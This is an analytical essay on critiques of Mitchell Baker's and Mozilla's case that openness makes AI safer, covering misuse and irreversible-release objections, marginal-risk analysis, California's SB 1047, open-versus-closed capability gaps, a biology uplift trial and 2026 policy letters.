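# Criticisms of Mitchell Baker's and Mozilla's Case for Openness in AI Safety

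## Baker's and Mozilla's case that openness makes AI safer

Mozilla is the American nonprofit group behind the Firefox browser. It grew out of the open-source movement, whose members publish their programs' source code so that anyone can read, change and reuse it. Since 2023, Mozilla and its co-founder, Mitchell Baker, have argued that artificial intelligence needs the same openness, and that AI is less safe when a few companies build it in secret. Researchers who worry about AI risk reply that anyone can misuse a published model and that nobody can recall it. Most of them addressed the general argument for open models and did not name Baker or Mozilla. A separate criticism is that AI drew Mozilla away from Firefox.

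Baker trained as a lawyer and joined Netscape, an early browser company, in 1994. When Netscape published its browser's source code in 1998, she wrote the licences under which outsiders could use it, including the Mozilla Public License. She took charge of the Mozilla project the next year and kept running it as a volunteer after AOL, which by then owned Netscape, laid her off in 2001. She became president of the Mozilla Foundation when it launched in 2003. She was chief executive of the Mozilla Corporation from 2005 to 2008 and again from 2020 until February 2024, when she stepped down but remained chair. In February 2025 Mozilla announced that she had left the boards of both organisations. In *Building a better world through technology*, Baker (2025) wrote that she would pursue the same mission outside Mozilla. Mozilla's publications since she left cannot be attributed to her.

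The Foundation is a charity. It set up the Corporation, which makes Firefox, as a wholly owned, taxable subsidiary. Baker (2005) wrote in *Organizing the Mozilla Project* that the Foundation did this because Firefox's success had brought chances to earn money with commercial partners, and because nonprofit law, though well developed for museums and universities, offered little guidance to a charity that distributes consumer software. The structure changed in June 2026. According to Mozilla, a new nonprofit called Mozilla.org now owns the Corporation and its sister companies, and the Foundation appoints most of Mozilla.org's board.

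### What counts as open

A modern AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and offers access only through its own service, so it can monitor use and withdraw access. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, even if the developer hasn't published the training data or code. Open-source AI is a stricter standard that also requires the code and information about the training data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, has issued a definition of open-source AI, but *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) still describes the question of what qualifies as unsettled.

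In everyday usage, including Mozilla's, "open source" has a looser meaning. In comments to the US standards agency NIST, Mozilla (2024) described the models that people "loosely" call open source as having public weights, free downloads and generally permissive licences, which amounts to open weights. The distinction matters for a safety argument because outsiders who have a model's weights but not its data can test the model but can't trace where its behaviour came from.

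Mozilla argues that openness comes in degrees. In 2024 it convened researchers, companies and civil-society groups with Columbia University, which led to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François et al., 2024), later published in a computing journal. As Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI* summarises it, a system can have open weights but closed data, or open code but poor documentation. Under the framework, nobody can judge a model's safety from its weights alone, because the safeguards, moderation and governance around it also affect its risk. However, people who download the weights choose their own safeguards.

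### The Joint Statement

Critics of Mozilla's position first have to answer its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which is barely a page long. The statement dates from the week of the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its first two signatories were Camille François of Columbia and Mark Surman, then president of the Mozilla Foundation. On 7 November, they wrote in *A Third Way on AI* that they had signed it the week before, along with more than 1,500 others. The number of signatories later reached 1,821.

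Baker is eleventh on the list of signatories, among people who agree on little else. Yann LeCun of Meta and Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral had a commercial interest in open models, while Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League came from groups that campaign against the harms of AI. Ministers from France and Taiwan also signed. The signatories acknowledged that they held different views on how developers should manage and release open-source AI, so Baker's signature does not commit her to publishing the weights of every model, however capable. The text was also a collective one, and its wording is not hers alone.

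The signatories concede that openly available models carry risks, since people can abuse them and developers without the right skills can deploy them, but they say the same is true of proprietary technology. This comparison doesn't settle how much harm a release adds. Surman and François went further in their commentary, claiming that internet history shows proprietary technologies to be "just as likely to be abused", but they offered no figures. By March 2024 Mozilla had a more careful argument. In a joint letter organised with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington advocacy group, Mozilla (2024) asked the US Commerce Department to judge open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds beyond what closed models and other existing tools already make possible.

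The signatories also argue from history that wider access and more public scrutiny have repeatedly made technology safer. They give no examples, but related documents do. Surman and François mention critical bugs that open source had helped to catch in AI development tools. Mozilla's *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI*, a later text with other signatories, cites encryption, whose spread alarmed many politicians in the early years of the commercial internet. In *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI*, Surman, Bdeir and colleagues (2024) say that Firefox broke Microsoft's near-monopoly on browsers and raised the standard of privacy and security across the industry. These are good examples, but they show different things. The bugs show what inspecting code can do, encryption shows the value of a protective technique that everyone may use, and Firefox shows the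 effect of competition. None of the examples concerns a trained model, since even the bugs were in ordinary software used by AI developers.

The signatories argue that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation can concentrate power and so hurt competition and innovation. Surman and François said they meant government licences for large language models, which the summit had seemed to favour. Mozilla was blunter the following spring, when it wrote that the companies citing fears of misuse had "a clear agenda to stifle competition" underneath. Perhaps some did, but a company that gains from a warning may still be right about how large the danger is.

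The stronger part of the argument about power is the link Surman, Bdeir and colleagues draw between concentration and safety. They contend that when few companies control a technology, independent research shrinks, the public and regulators see less, and newcomers who would build more responsibly cannot enter the market. In their view, competition is therefore one of the means to safety as well as a good in itself.

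All this supports the statement's central sentence, which rejects as "naive at best, dangerous at worst" the idea that tight proprietary control is the only path to protection from society-scale harm. Because of the word "only", someone who wants to keep a handful of the most capable models closed, and is happy to see the rest published, could agree with that sentence. The statement's last line, that openness is "an antidote, not a poison", goes much further. Within days, Surman and François retreated to the milder reading and called open source neither a silver bullet nor a danger.

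How, then, is openness supposed to produce safety? The signatories name three routes, and they differ in how much openness they need.

Independent research needs the most access. Outsiders can do little more with a closed service than send it questions and read the answers. *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process* (2024), which Mozilla helped to organise, cites work by Stephen Casper and colleagues on access to a model's weights, its activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer) and its gradients (which show how a small change in each weight would alter the result). With these, an auditor can mount stronger test attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly and train it further to see how it changes. NTIA, the American agency that received the letter, had already accepted much of this argument in its request for comments, where it noted that open models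 can bring more experts, academics and security specialists into oversight.

The second route, public scrutiny, requires much less openness. The signatories describe helping regulators adopt tools for monitoring large AI systems. A regulator could use such tools under a confidentiality agreement while the weights stayed private. This is a strong argument for transparency towards public authorities, but justifying the public release of weights would take a further step, such as a reason to doubt that regulators will look hard enough when nobody else can check.

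The signatories' remaining argument is that openness makes AI safer by lowering the barriers to entry for "new players focused on creating responsible AI". Training a large model is expensive, and a newcomer who starts from published weights avoids most of the cost. But free weights lower the barrier for everybody, and the signatories do not say why the responsible newcomers should matter most.

### In Baker's own words

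Baker wrote less about AI safety than the attention to her signature might suggest, and what she did write has fewer qualifications than the joint statement she signed. Her fullest treatment is an essay for Mozilla's 2024 annual report, *For the sake of our digital future, open source must win*, which compares the AI industry to the software industry of the 1990s, with a few large companies controlling a market that others can hardly enter. She writes that today's AI systems are "black boxes" and that people do not know what these systems are doing or how they reach decisions. She argues that closed systems based on secrecy have not made people safer online, and that AI is no different, except that it is less trustworthy and the consequences are greater. The essay omits the joint statement's admission that people can abuse open models.

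She expanded on the comparison with software a few months later, in a talk on 2 February 2025 at FOSDEM, a yearly gathering of open-source developers in Brussels. In *What FLOSS Means in the AI World* (FLOSS stands for free/libre and open-source software), Baker (2025) disagreed with those who think that nothing from the past applies to AI, calling its rise "same, same, only different". To people who say that AI costs too much for open development, she answered that serious open-source software had never been cheap either. Linux took a decade, and AOL had probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars on Mozilla before it launched. She granted that open-source software grew up in obscurity and had time to work out its habits, whereas AI is developing in what she called a carnival atmosphere, with money pouring in.

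Baker spoke briefly about security, recalling that in the early years of open-source software people constantly told her that open meant less secure. She would reply that open code is more secure, and that users of closed products do not know how insecure those products are. She expected to have the same argument about AI and thought her side was well prepared for it. She treated the rivalry between states over AI as a separate security question, which she called very new and probably unknown to her community. She did not mention deliberate misuse of a model, such as for a cyberattack, in discussing either question. By security she mostly meant flaws in the software people use, which is a narrower subject than the one the delegates at Bletchley had been discussing.

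An audience member pointed out that people can open a model such as Meta's Llama and still not see much of what is happening inside it. Baker, who said she was speaking for herself and not for Mozilla, replied that she hoped the Open Source Initiative's definition, which does not require the training data, was only "a moment in time", and that the community would come to ask for more. She suggested judging openness by whether others could reproduce the system, which would require the data. This is a fair answer to the question of what should count as open, but it does less to address her own complaint about black boxes, since a reproducible model may be as hard to understand as any other. Researchers who have the weights can look for explanations in them, but can't simply read them off.

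Ten days after the talk, and a week before she left the boards, Baker signed Mozilla's *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), a post about the summit, where she had sat on the steering committee. She recalled that the Bletchley summit had treated open-source AI as a risk, and welcomed a growing recognition that openness is essential to safety.

Mozilla has continued to make the case without her. Surman (2026) wrote in June that transparency can make AI "safe and accountable by design". Mozilla has also done some of the practical work that the joint statement only called for. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) reports on a second meeting with Columbia, held in San Francisco in November 2024, where participants mapped the filters and other tools that developers can put around an open model to make it safer to deploy.

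### The argument at its strongest

In broad terms, Baker and Mozilla argue that any powerful AI system will have faults that its makers miss or would rather not discuss. More people will find more of these faults if they have real access, but a company that controls access also controls who can look and what they may publish. Keeping models closed does not prevent abuse, because people abuse closed models too, and it leaves a few companies in charge of the technology and of most of the evidence about it. On this view, secrecy is certain to reduce scrutiny and competition, while the protection it offers is at best partial. In her farewell post, Baker called the alternative "trust but verify".

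This is a serious argument, and it does not require believing that open models are harmless. But it assumes that the lessons of open-source software carry over to model weights, which neither Baker nor Mozilla argued for at any length. Publishing a program's code helps both attackers and defenders. Experience suggests that it helps defenders more, because someone who finds a flaw can fix it and the fix can be sent to the people who run the program. For the same to be true of weights, outsiders would have to be able to use their access to find and fix faults, the fixed version would have to replace the faulty one where it matters, and the good that defenders do with a model would have to outweigh the harm others can do with it.

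## The objection from misuse and irreversible release, 2023 to 2024

Open-source software becomes safer when fixes reach the people who run it. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argue that fixes to powerful AI models may never reach the people they most need to reach. Several of them worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. They use "open source" to mean open weights, and they were writing about open release in general, not responding to Baker or Mozilla.

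The objection is that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights. A company that runs its model as a service can watch for abuse, cut off a customer, and correct or withdraw the model. After publishing the weights, it can do none of these things. It can close its own download page, but people who already have the files can keep and share them. Users can remove the safeguards trained into the model and run it on their own machines, where the developer can't see what they ask it. A licence may forbid harmful uses, but breaches are hard to trace, and somebody planning a serious attack is unlikely to comply. If the developer later finds a dangerous flaw and publishes a corrected model, nobody has to switch to it, and people exploiting the flaw have a good reason to keep using the old one.

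This matters more because running a large model costs far less than training one, so more people can afford it. Seger and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to train the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, while running it cost between 0.2 and 6 cents for a 750-word prompt. The cost of training therefore no longer keeps criminals from using a model once someone else has trained it and released it for free.

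They accept that open source has done substantial net good, and they thought the models of 2023 arguably fell short of the most extreme dangers. They argue only that some models likely to appear soon would be too risky to publish, at least at first. For those models, they recommend releasing in stages or giving deep access to outside auditors whom the developer has not picked. This answers part of Mozilla's case, since researchers can study a model's weights without everybody else having them. It doesn't remove Mozilla's worry about who controls access, because somebody still has to choose the auditors.

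### Where the comparison with software fails

Baker replied to people who doubted the security of open code that it had turned out to be more secure. Seger and colleagues agree that it often has. To explain why models may differ, they use an earlier analysis by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe of when publication helps defenders more than attackers. In that analysis, this depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, how well each side can use it, how many people will work on defences, whether a good fix exists, and how easily the fix spreads.

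Software does well on these counts. Attackers can often find flaws without help, so secrecy gives little protection. A patch is usually quick to write, fixes the problem completely and reaches most machines through automatic updates. With models, researchers may not be able to find the source of bad behaviour, and a remedy often reduces the behaviour without ending it. A developer also can't push an update to copies it doesn't control.

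Some of these differences are only of degree. Nobody can recall published code either, and Seger and colleagues note that developers who build on open-source software more often than not fail to install patches. The comparison with software also holds quite well for honest users and ordinary faults. For example, a hospital whose open model gives wrong answers wants a better version, just as it wants a patch for its browser.

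The comparison between browser updates and model updates fails because they protect different people. An old copy of Firefox mainly endangers the person using it, who therefore has a reason to update. A safety update to a model often removes an ability from the user to protect somebody else. Seger and colleagues give the mild example of people who keep an older image generator because they want to make nude art. An attacker has the same incentive to keep an older model, but for a harmful purpose. This is probably the strongest part of the objection, and Baker's remarks about security do not answer it.

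Still, Seger and colleagues call the conclusion that open release favours attackers "tentative", because the balance varies with the model and its use, and defences may improve. Defenders can also do things other than repair the model. If a model helps criminals find holes in a bank's software, for example, the bank can close the holes.

### A demand for exemption

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a popular newsletter on AI, made a more combative version of the objection in November 2023. He was answering a letter about President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. The letter's signatories complained that the order defined risky models too broadly and might unduly restrict open source. They included Marc Andreessen and others at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the economist Tyler Cowen, and Yann LeCun, who had also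 signed Mozilla's Joint Statement. No AI-risk researcher appears to have published a reply that names the Joint Statement.

Mowshowitz argued that any sane society would impose safety duties on people who release dangerous models. A proper test of an open model would have to cover every modification that others could cheaply make, because the developer is in effect releasing those too. An open developer can't guarantee the results of such modifications and can't undo the release. In his view, advocates who ask the law to spare open source are therefore asking it to exempt open developers from duties they cannot meet. He answered the complaint that only large companies could afford to comply by saying that if only they can show that a dangerous model is safe, then either they alone should build such models or nobody should.

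Supporters of open models accept part of this argument. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) say that open developers would find it difficult, "if not impossible", to meet duties covering what other people do with a model. They take this as a reason to demand strong evidence before imposing such duties, whereas Mowshowitz takes it as a reason not to release. Who is right depends on how dangerous the models are, which Mowshowitz's argument doesn't establish. He saw much value in open source as long as it excluded sufficiently advanced models.

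### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and their 23 co-authors came mainly from universities and from organisations that favour openness. One worked at Mozilla.ai, a Mozilla company, and two others, Stella Biderman and Alondra Nelson, had signed the Joint Statement. They grant that release is irreversible and that developers can't monitor open models. But they argue that critics should measure a release's marginal risk. They propose six steps for doing so, and work through them for one kind of cyberattack, in which an attacker uses a model to search software for flaws:

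1. Identify the threat. Attackers could automate the search for flaws, and they range from lone hackers to states.
2. Describe the risk without open models. It is already considerable, because an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender must deal with all of them, and free tools for finding flaws have existed for years.
3. Describe the existing defences. Organisations protect their systems in layers, run the same search tools themselves, and pay outsiders who report flaws.
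4. Look for evidence of added risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which attackers had succeeded at this with an open model. A closed developer can monitor its users, but searching for flaws is also what honest security staff do, so the developer may not recognise an attack.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to any new risk. They can use language models too, and have better access to their own systems than an attacker has.
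6. State the assumptions. The analysis supposes that defenders will keep their lead in tools and invest in using them, and that better models will not greatly change the balance.

They concluded that the marginal risk in this case was low at the time. But using the same method, they found that open models already posed a considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people, where there were clear cases of harm and good defences seemed hard to find.

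Across all the kinds of misuse they surveyed, they mainly found that existing research was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk, which does not mean that the risk is low. They examined seven earlier studies, including one by Seger and colleagues, and judged the analysis incomplete in six, but added that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong.

This is a good reply to anyone who only lists frightening things a model might do. It is less good as a rule for deciding what to release, and Kapoor and colleagues do not offer it as one. They say their method doesn't weigh benefits against risks or cover dangers nobody has thought of, and they leave out scenarios in which AI itself takes control. A finding of low risk can also go out of date at the sixth step, and later measurements of what models can do would test whether it has.

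The choice of baseline also matters. If each new model is compared with the open models already in circulation, every release may add only a little risk while the total risk grows large. When a release can't be undone, a lack of evidence of harm is less reassuring than usual, because some of the best evidence will appear only after the weights are released.

### When waiting is worth it

A small calculation shows how irreversibility affects the decision. The numbers are illustrative and do not estimate the risk of any real model. Let T be the benefit of releasing a model now, d the part of that benefit lost by waiting, L the harm if the model proves dangerous, and p the chance that it does. Releasing now is worth T − pL on average. Suppose that waiting reveals any danger and that the developer then withholds a dangerous model. Waiting is worth (1 − p)(T − d), and it is the better choice when

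p > d / (L − T + d), provided that L > T − d.

With T = 60, d = 6 and L = 200, the threshold is 6/146, or about 4%. At a 5% chance of danger, releasing at once is worth 50 and waiting is worth 51.3. So it can be right to wait even when the model is probably safe and releasing it would do good on average. The problem is milder for a closed developer, which can release the model, watch what happens and withdraw it before all the harm has occurred.

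Mozilla could reasonably dispute the inputs. If delay lets a few companies entrench themselves, d may be much larger than 6, and at d = 20 the threshold rises to 12.5%. If waiting exposes only half of the dangerous models and the developer releases the others, the threshold doubles to about 8%, with d still at 6.

A common reply is that somebody else will release a similar model anyway. This lowers both the harm and the benefit that one's own release adds. If both fall by half, so that T = 30, d = 3 and L = 100, the threshold is 3/73, which is still about 4%. The threshold changes only if they shrink in different proportions. It rises to 13% if only the harm halves, and falls below 2% if only the benefits halve. Someone who makes this reply therefore has to explain why a second model would be little extra use to criminals but much extra use to everyone else. The other model's existence doesn't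 explain this by itself, though competition between suppliers might.

### Mozilla's case in Washington

A month after Kapoor and colleagues published their work, Mozilla asked the Commerce Department, in a joint letter signed by nearly 50 people and organisations, to look at marginal risk. According to Mozilla's summary, the signatories cited research from Stanford and Princeton that stressed how little evidence there was of new risks from open models. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a co-author of Kapoor's, said that the benefits of open models were "rather clear" while the added risks were not. This fairly describes the evidence, though Mozilla's summary omits the finding on sexual images. Given the same uncertainty, Bankston wanted the government to be cautious about regulating, while Seger and colleagues wanted developers to be cautious about releasing.

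Mozilla also promised that its own, longer submission would address claims about "unknown unknown" security risks, a category that Kapoor and colleagues had said their method could not cover.

The signatories also urged officials to regulate the uses of AI rather than the sharing of models. Mowshowitz had attacked this idea the previous autumn in *Reactions to the Executive Order* (2023). His argument, which did not mention Mozilla, was that once a capable model is public, people will do whatever it allows, and that policing every use would take far more intrusive surveillance than overseeing a few large training runs. This is persuasive for attackers who act in secret, but much less so for employers or lenders, whom a regulator can identify and fine.

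The Commerce Department's answer suited Mozilla. On 30 July 2024, its NTIA recommended gathering more evidence before regulating open models, according to *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* (2024), a summary by the law firm Fenwick.

### California's SB 1047

The dispute was sharper in California, where Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have turned much of the objection into law. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), the June version required a developer to write a safety plan before training and be able to shut the model down. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It could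 not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

These duties were difficult for open models because they extended to "derivatives", which included copies that other people had modified. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* noted that the only way to comply might be to withhold the weights. Mowshowitz told the newsletter that if the bill stopped such models, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped".

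On 8 August, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener asking for changes to the bill. EleutherAI is a research group that builds open models, and Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing them. The three organizations welcomed the bill's plan for a public computing cluster, but objected that developers would have to give "reasonable assurance" of safety without knowing what would count. They also thought that a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have too much freedom to decide which models the law covered. Their main argument was that nobody can guarantee how others will use a general-purpose tool, just as the maker of a word processor can't promise that no one will use it to write a ransom note.

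The word processor analogy is right about control but weak on marginal risk. A kidnapper without a word processor can still write by hand, whereas the bill targeted models that would make a catastrophe substantially easier to cause.

Wiener amended the bill a week later. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law, and removed the Frontier Model Division. People who spent less than $10 million on further training of a covered model would have no duties under the bill. Developers would be liable only for harms they had caused or "materially enabled", which excluded cases where an attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. This limit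 is close to the marginal-risk test that Mozilla had asked for in Washington.

Supporters had also answered the fear that the law would require a remote off switch in every open model. An earlier amendment, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. The committee assured the open-source community that the models it downloaded would contain no "immutable kill switch". Zeff's *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (2024) quoted Wiener as saying that he had already made significant changes for the sake of open source. These concessions were real, but they helped people who build on open models more than those who release them, because the original developer remained responsible for modified versions that cost less than $10 million to make, which would include nearly all of them.

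Two Democratic members of Congress from California, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), still objected to the bill. They wrote on 19 August that it would push developers towards closed models and could not stop someone from publishing a model in another state. They also claimed that openness is critical to safety, but the only source they cited for this was Mozilla's Joint Statement, which offered no evidence of its own.

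After the legislature passed the bill on 29 August, Mozilla acknowledged "many of the positive changes" but said that the bill would still make AI "less safe — not more". It asked Governor Gavin Newsom to pursue alternatives, which amounted to asking for a veto. It singled out one provision, the power to set computing thresholds without a duty to update them as AI proved safe, which it feared would hurt startups and academics. This is a weak example because, as the committee had pointed out in June, only new legislation could change the $100 million minimum, and few startups or universities spend that much on training one model. Mozilla also did not say what should happen if a published model turned out to be dangerous.

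Criticism of Mozilla by name was rare and carried little authority. An anonymous forum post, *Mozilla encourages Gavin Newsom to veto popular AI regulation bill*, complained that Mozilla had joined Google, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI in opposing a measure with wide public support. Siding with these companies is awkward for an organisation that presents itself as a check on large technology firms, but it has no bearing on whether the bill was a good one.

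Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of September. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who had campaigned against it, welcomed the veto in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* and wrote that open source had come closer to a major blow than many people realised. Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose report led to a narrower bill, SB 53, in 2025. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), SB 53 relied mainly on transparency. The largest developers would have to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each model they released. Open developers can meet these requirements because they don't have to guarantee how other people will use the weights.

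## The dispute over more capable open-weight models, 2025 to 2026

In 2024 Mozilla pressed officials to judge open models by their marginal risk. Within a year, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), to which expert delegations from 30 countries contributed, recorded a "high-level consensus" in favour of this approach. The report states just as firmly the critics' main point that nobody can withdraw every copy of a published model or make sure that every copy gets a safety update.

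The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), keeps both points and warns that small increases in risk can build up over many releases. The experts note that when a site such as Hugging Face takes a model down, casual users may not find another copy, but determined ones still can. Attackers may also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

The same experts accept that if a model is too weak to be dangerous, the benefits of publishing it may outweigh the added risk. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how capable open models have become.

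### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in months, counting from when a closed model first performed as well as today's best open one. Their estimates differ partly because they use different tests.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability. On that index, open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months, so the gap was not steadily narrowing by this measure.

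Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. The estimate uses data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, in hours of work for a skilled person. In Mozilla's fit, this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a lag of 4.4 months means that the best closed model can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long. For open models, the length doubles every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but Mozilla itself calls the calculation simplified, which makes it weak support for such a forecast.

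Mozilla also cites the testing company Artificial Analysis, whose ranking of models by general ability measures the gap in points instead of months. On 1 September 2026, the top four models were closed and the next four were open, with the best open model three points behind the leader.

The misuse objection depends less on a model's general ability than on its skill at particular harmful tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that two Chinese open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier on tests of hacking skills. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. According to The Decoder, one of the institute's tests consists of 70 tasks, such as finding flaws in software and breaking cryptography. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched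 a Claude model from February.

The estimates are compatible, and they all indicate a short lag. But a lag in months doesn't show how dangerous the open model is. Four months is very little time to prepare if the best closed model can break into a hospital's network, but an open model with the same lag is of little concern if the closed one can do little harm. The lag also doesn't measure safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given.

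### A trial in a biology laboratory

Biological weapons are the misuse that most concerns critics, and for years the evidence about that risk came mainly from written tests. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, in a laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants received no training in laboratory technique and had to work out which materials to request.

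This design measures marginal risk directly by comparing what people can do with AI to what they could already do by searching the web. The result was reassuring because AI did not raise the completion rate. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

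Other results were less reassuring. 69% of people with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, and they finished about six days sooner. More people with AI also reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the data were consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a 2.6-fold improvement.

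So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, since models, tools and people's skill in using them are improving.

The trial used closed models from mid-2025 with their safety filters switched off, which makes them a fairly good stand-in for open models of similar ability. All the estimates above put open models at roughly that level by the summer of 2026. The trial is good evidence that the open models of about that time would not have given many novices a virologist's skills. It is weak evidence about the stronger models that have followed, and it did not test trained biologists.

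### The letter of July 2026

In July 2026 the argument returned to Washington, where parts of the Trump administration were weighing restrictions on Chinese models, according to PPC Land. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 had shown how strong Chinese open models had become, and some officials saw American companies' reliance on them as a security risk.

The industry answered with an open letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Mozilla signed. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by early August, including Google and OpenAI, which both sell access to closed models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) noted that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign.

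The letter concedes more than the Joint Statement of 2023 did. Its signatories accept that developers can't control weights once they are published, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that a few closed models are single points of failure whose faults outsiders can't detect. They ask officials to avoid "premature restrictions" and to pay for computing power and shared training data.

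The point about single points of failure is good, but the point about defenders is weaker than it looks, because a bank or a hospital can already buy access to a closed model that is somewhat better than the open one. An open model helps defenders who can't afford that access, can't send their data to another company, or do legitimate security work that a closed model refuses. This benefit is real, but the signatories offer no evidence that it outweighs what the same model gives to attackers.

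Three days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the company's own position, responding to the letter in general without naming Mozilla. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would achieve little, because terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted tighter controls on chip exports, action against companies that copy American models on an industrial scale, and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

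Amodei rejected the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he wrote, a capable model might quickly help someone make a pandemic virus, whereas producing and distributing a vaccine would take years. He thought testing should decide such questions. His position is reasonable, but he left its consequence for open models mostly unstated. If a closed model fails a test, its developer can still sell it with stronger filters, but the developer of an open model that fails may have to leave it unpublished. Compulsory testing could therefore work much like a ban on the most capable open models, although it would rest on evidence about each model.

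Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". A decision not to ban is easier to reverse than the publication of a model. Officials could also help American companies produce better open models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had met several developers to discuss this. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, both members of Congress, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large companies to be able to shut a model down. It covers only models that a company runs for its customers, so it would not apply to published weights.

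### Mozilla's reply to the safety argument

Mozilla's fullest answer came at the end of July from its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026) challenged Amodei by name and directly addressed the point about recall, which Baker and the Joint Statement had not discussed.

Krikorian argues that the power to revoke access is part of a company's contract with its customers, not a feature of the model, so it can stop only customers, and the people Amodei fears "were never customers". But some of them were customers. Since 2024, OpenAI has repeatedly banned accounts that foreign influence campaigns were using to write posts and articles.

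The bans don't entirely refute Krikorian, because a banned operator can move to an open model that writes nearly as well. But if nobody had published such a model, the operator would have to buy access, steal the weights or train a model from scratch. Krikorian takes it for granted that capable open models are available, while the dispute is about whether to release more of them.

His case is stronger for models that already exist. An American law against publishing weights would have little effect on them, because Hugging Face already hosts two million open models and most of the developers that publish the strongest ones, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China and Mistral in France, are beyond the reach of American law. According to Mozilla's report, eight of the ten most heavily used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models,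 had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

Restraint may still be useful. Next year's models are not among the two million that already exist, and Amodei argues that China can't build models more powerful than America's without American chips, which gives Washington some indirect influence. Developers outside America can also choose to hold back. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, the company whose GLM-5.2 had refused nothing in SaferAI's test. They call open release irreversible and say it should face a lower threshold for danger than a closed service does. They also report that Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, first to chosen security partners for testing and then more widely, and published the weights only after its safety evaluations. This one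 release shows that a developer outside American jurisdiction can take the objection seriously, though it doesn't prove that Z.ai would withhold a model permanently.

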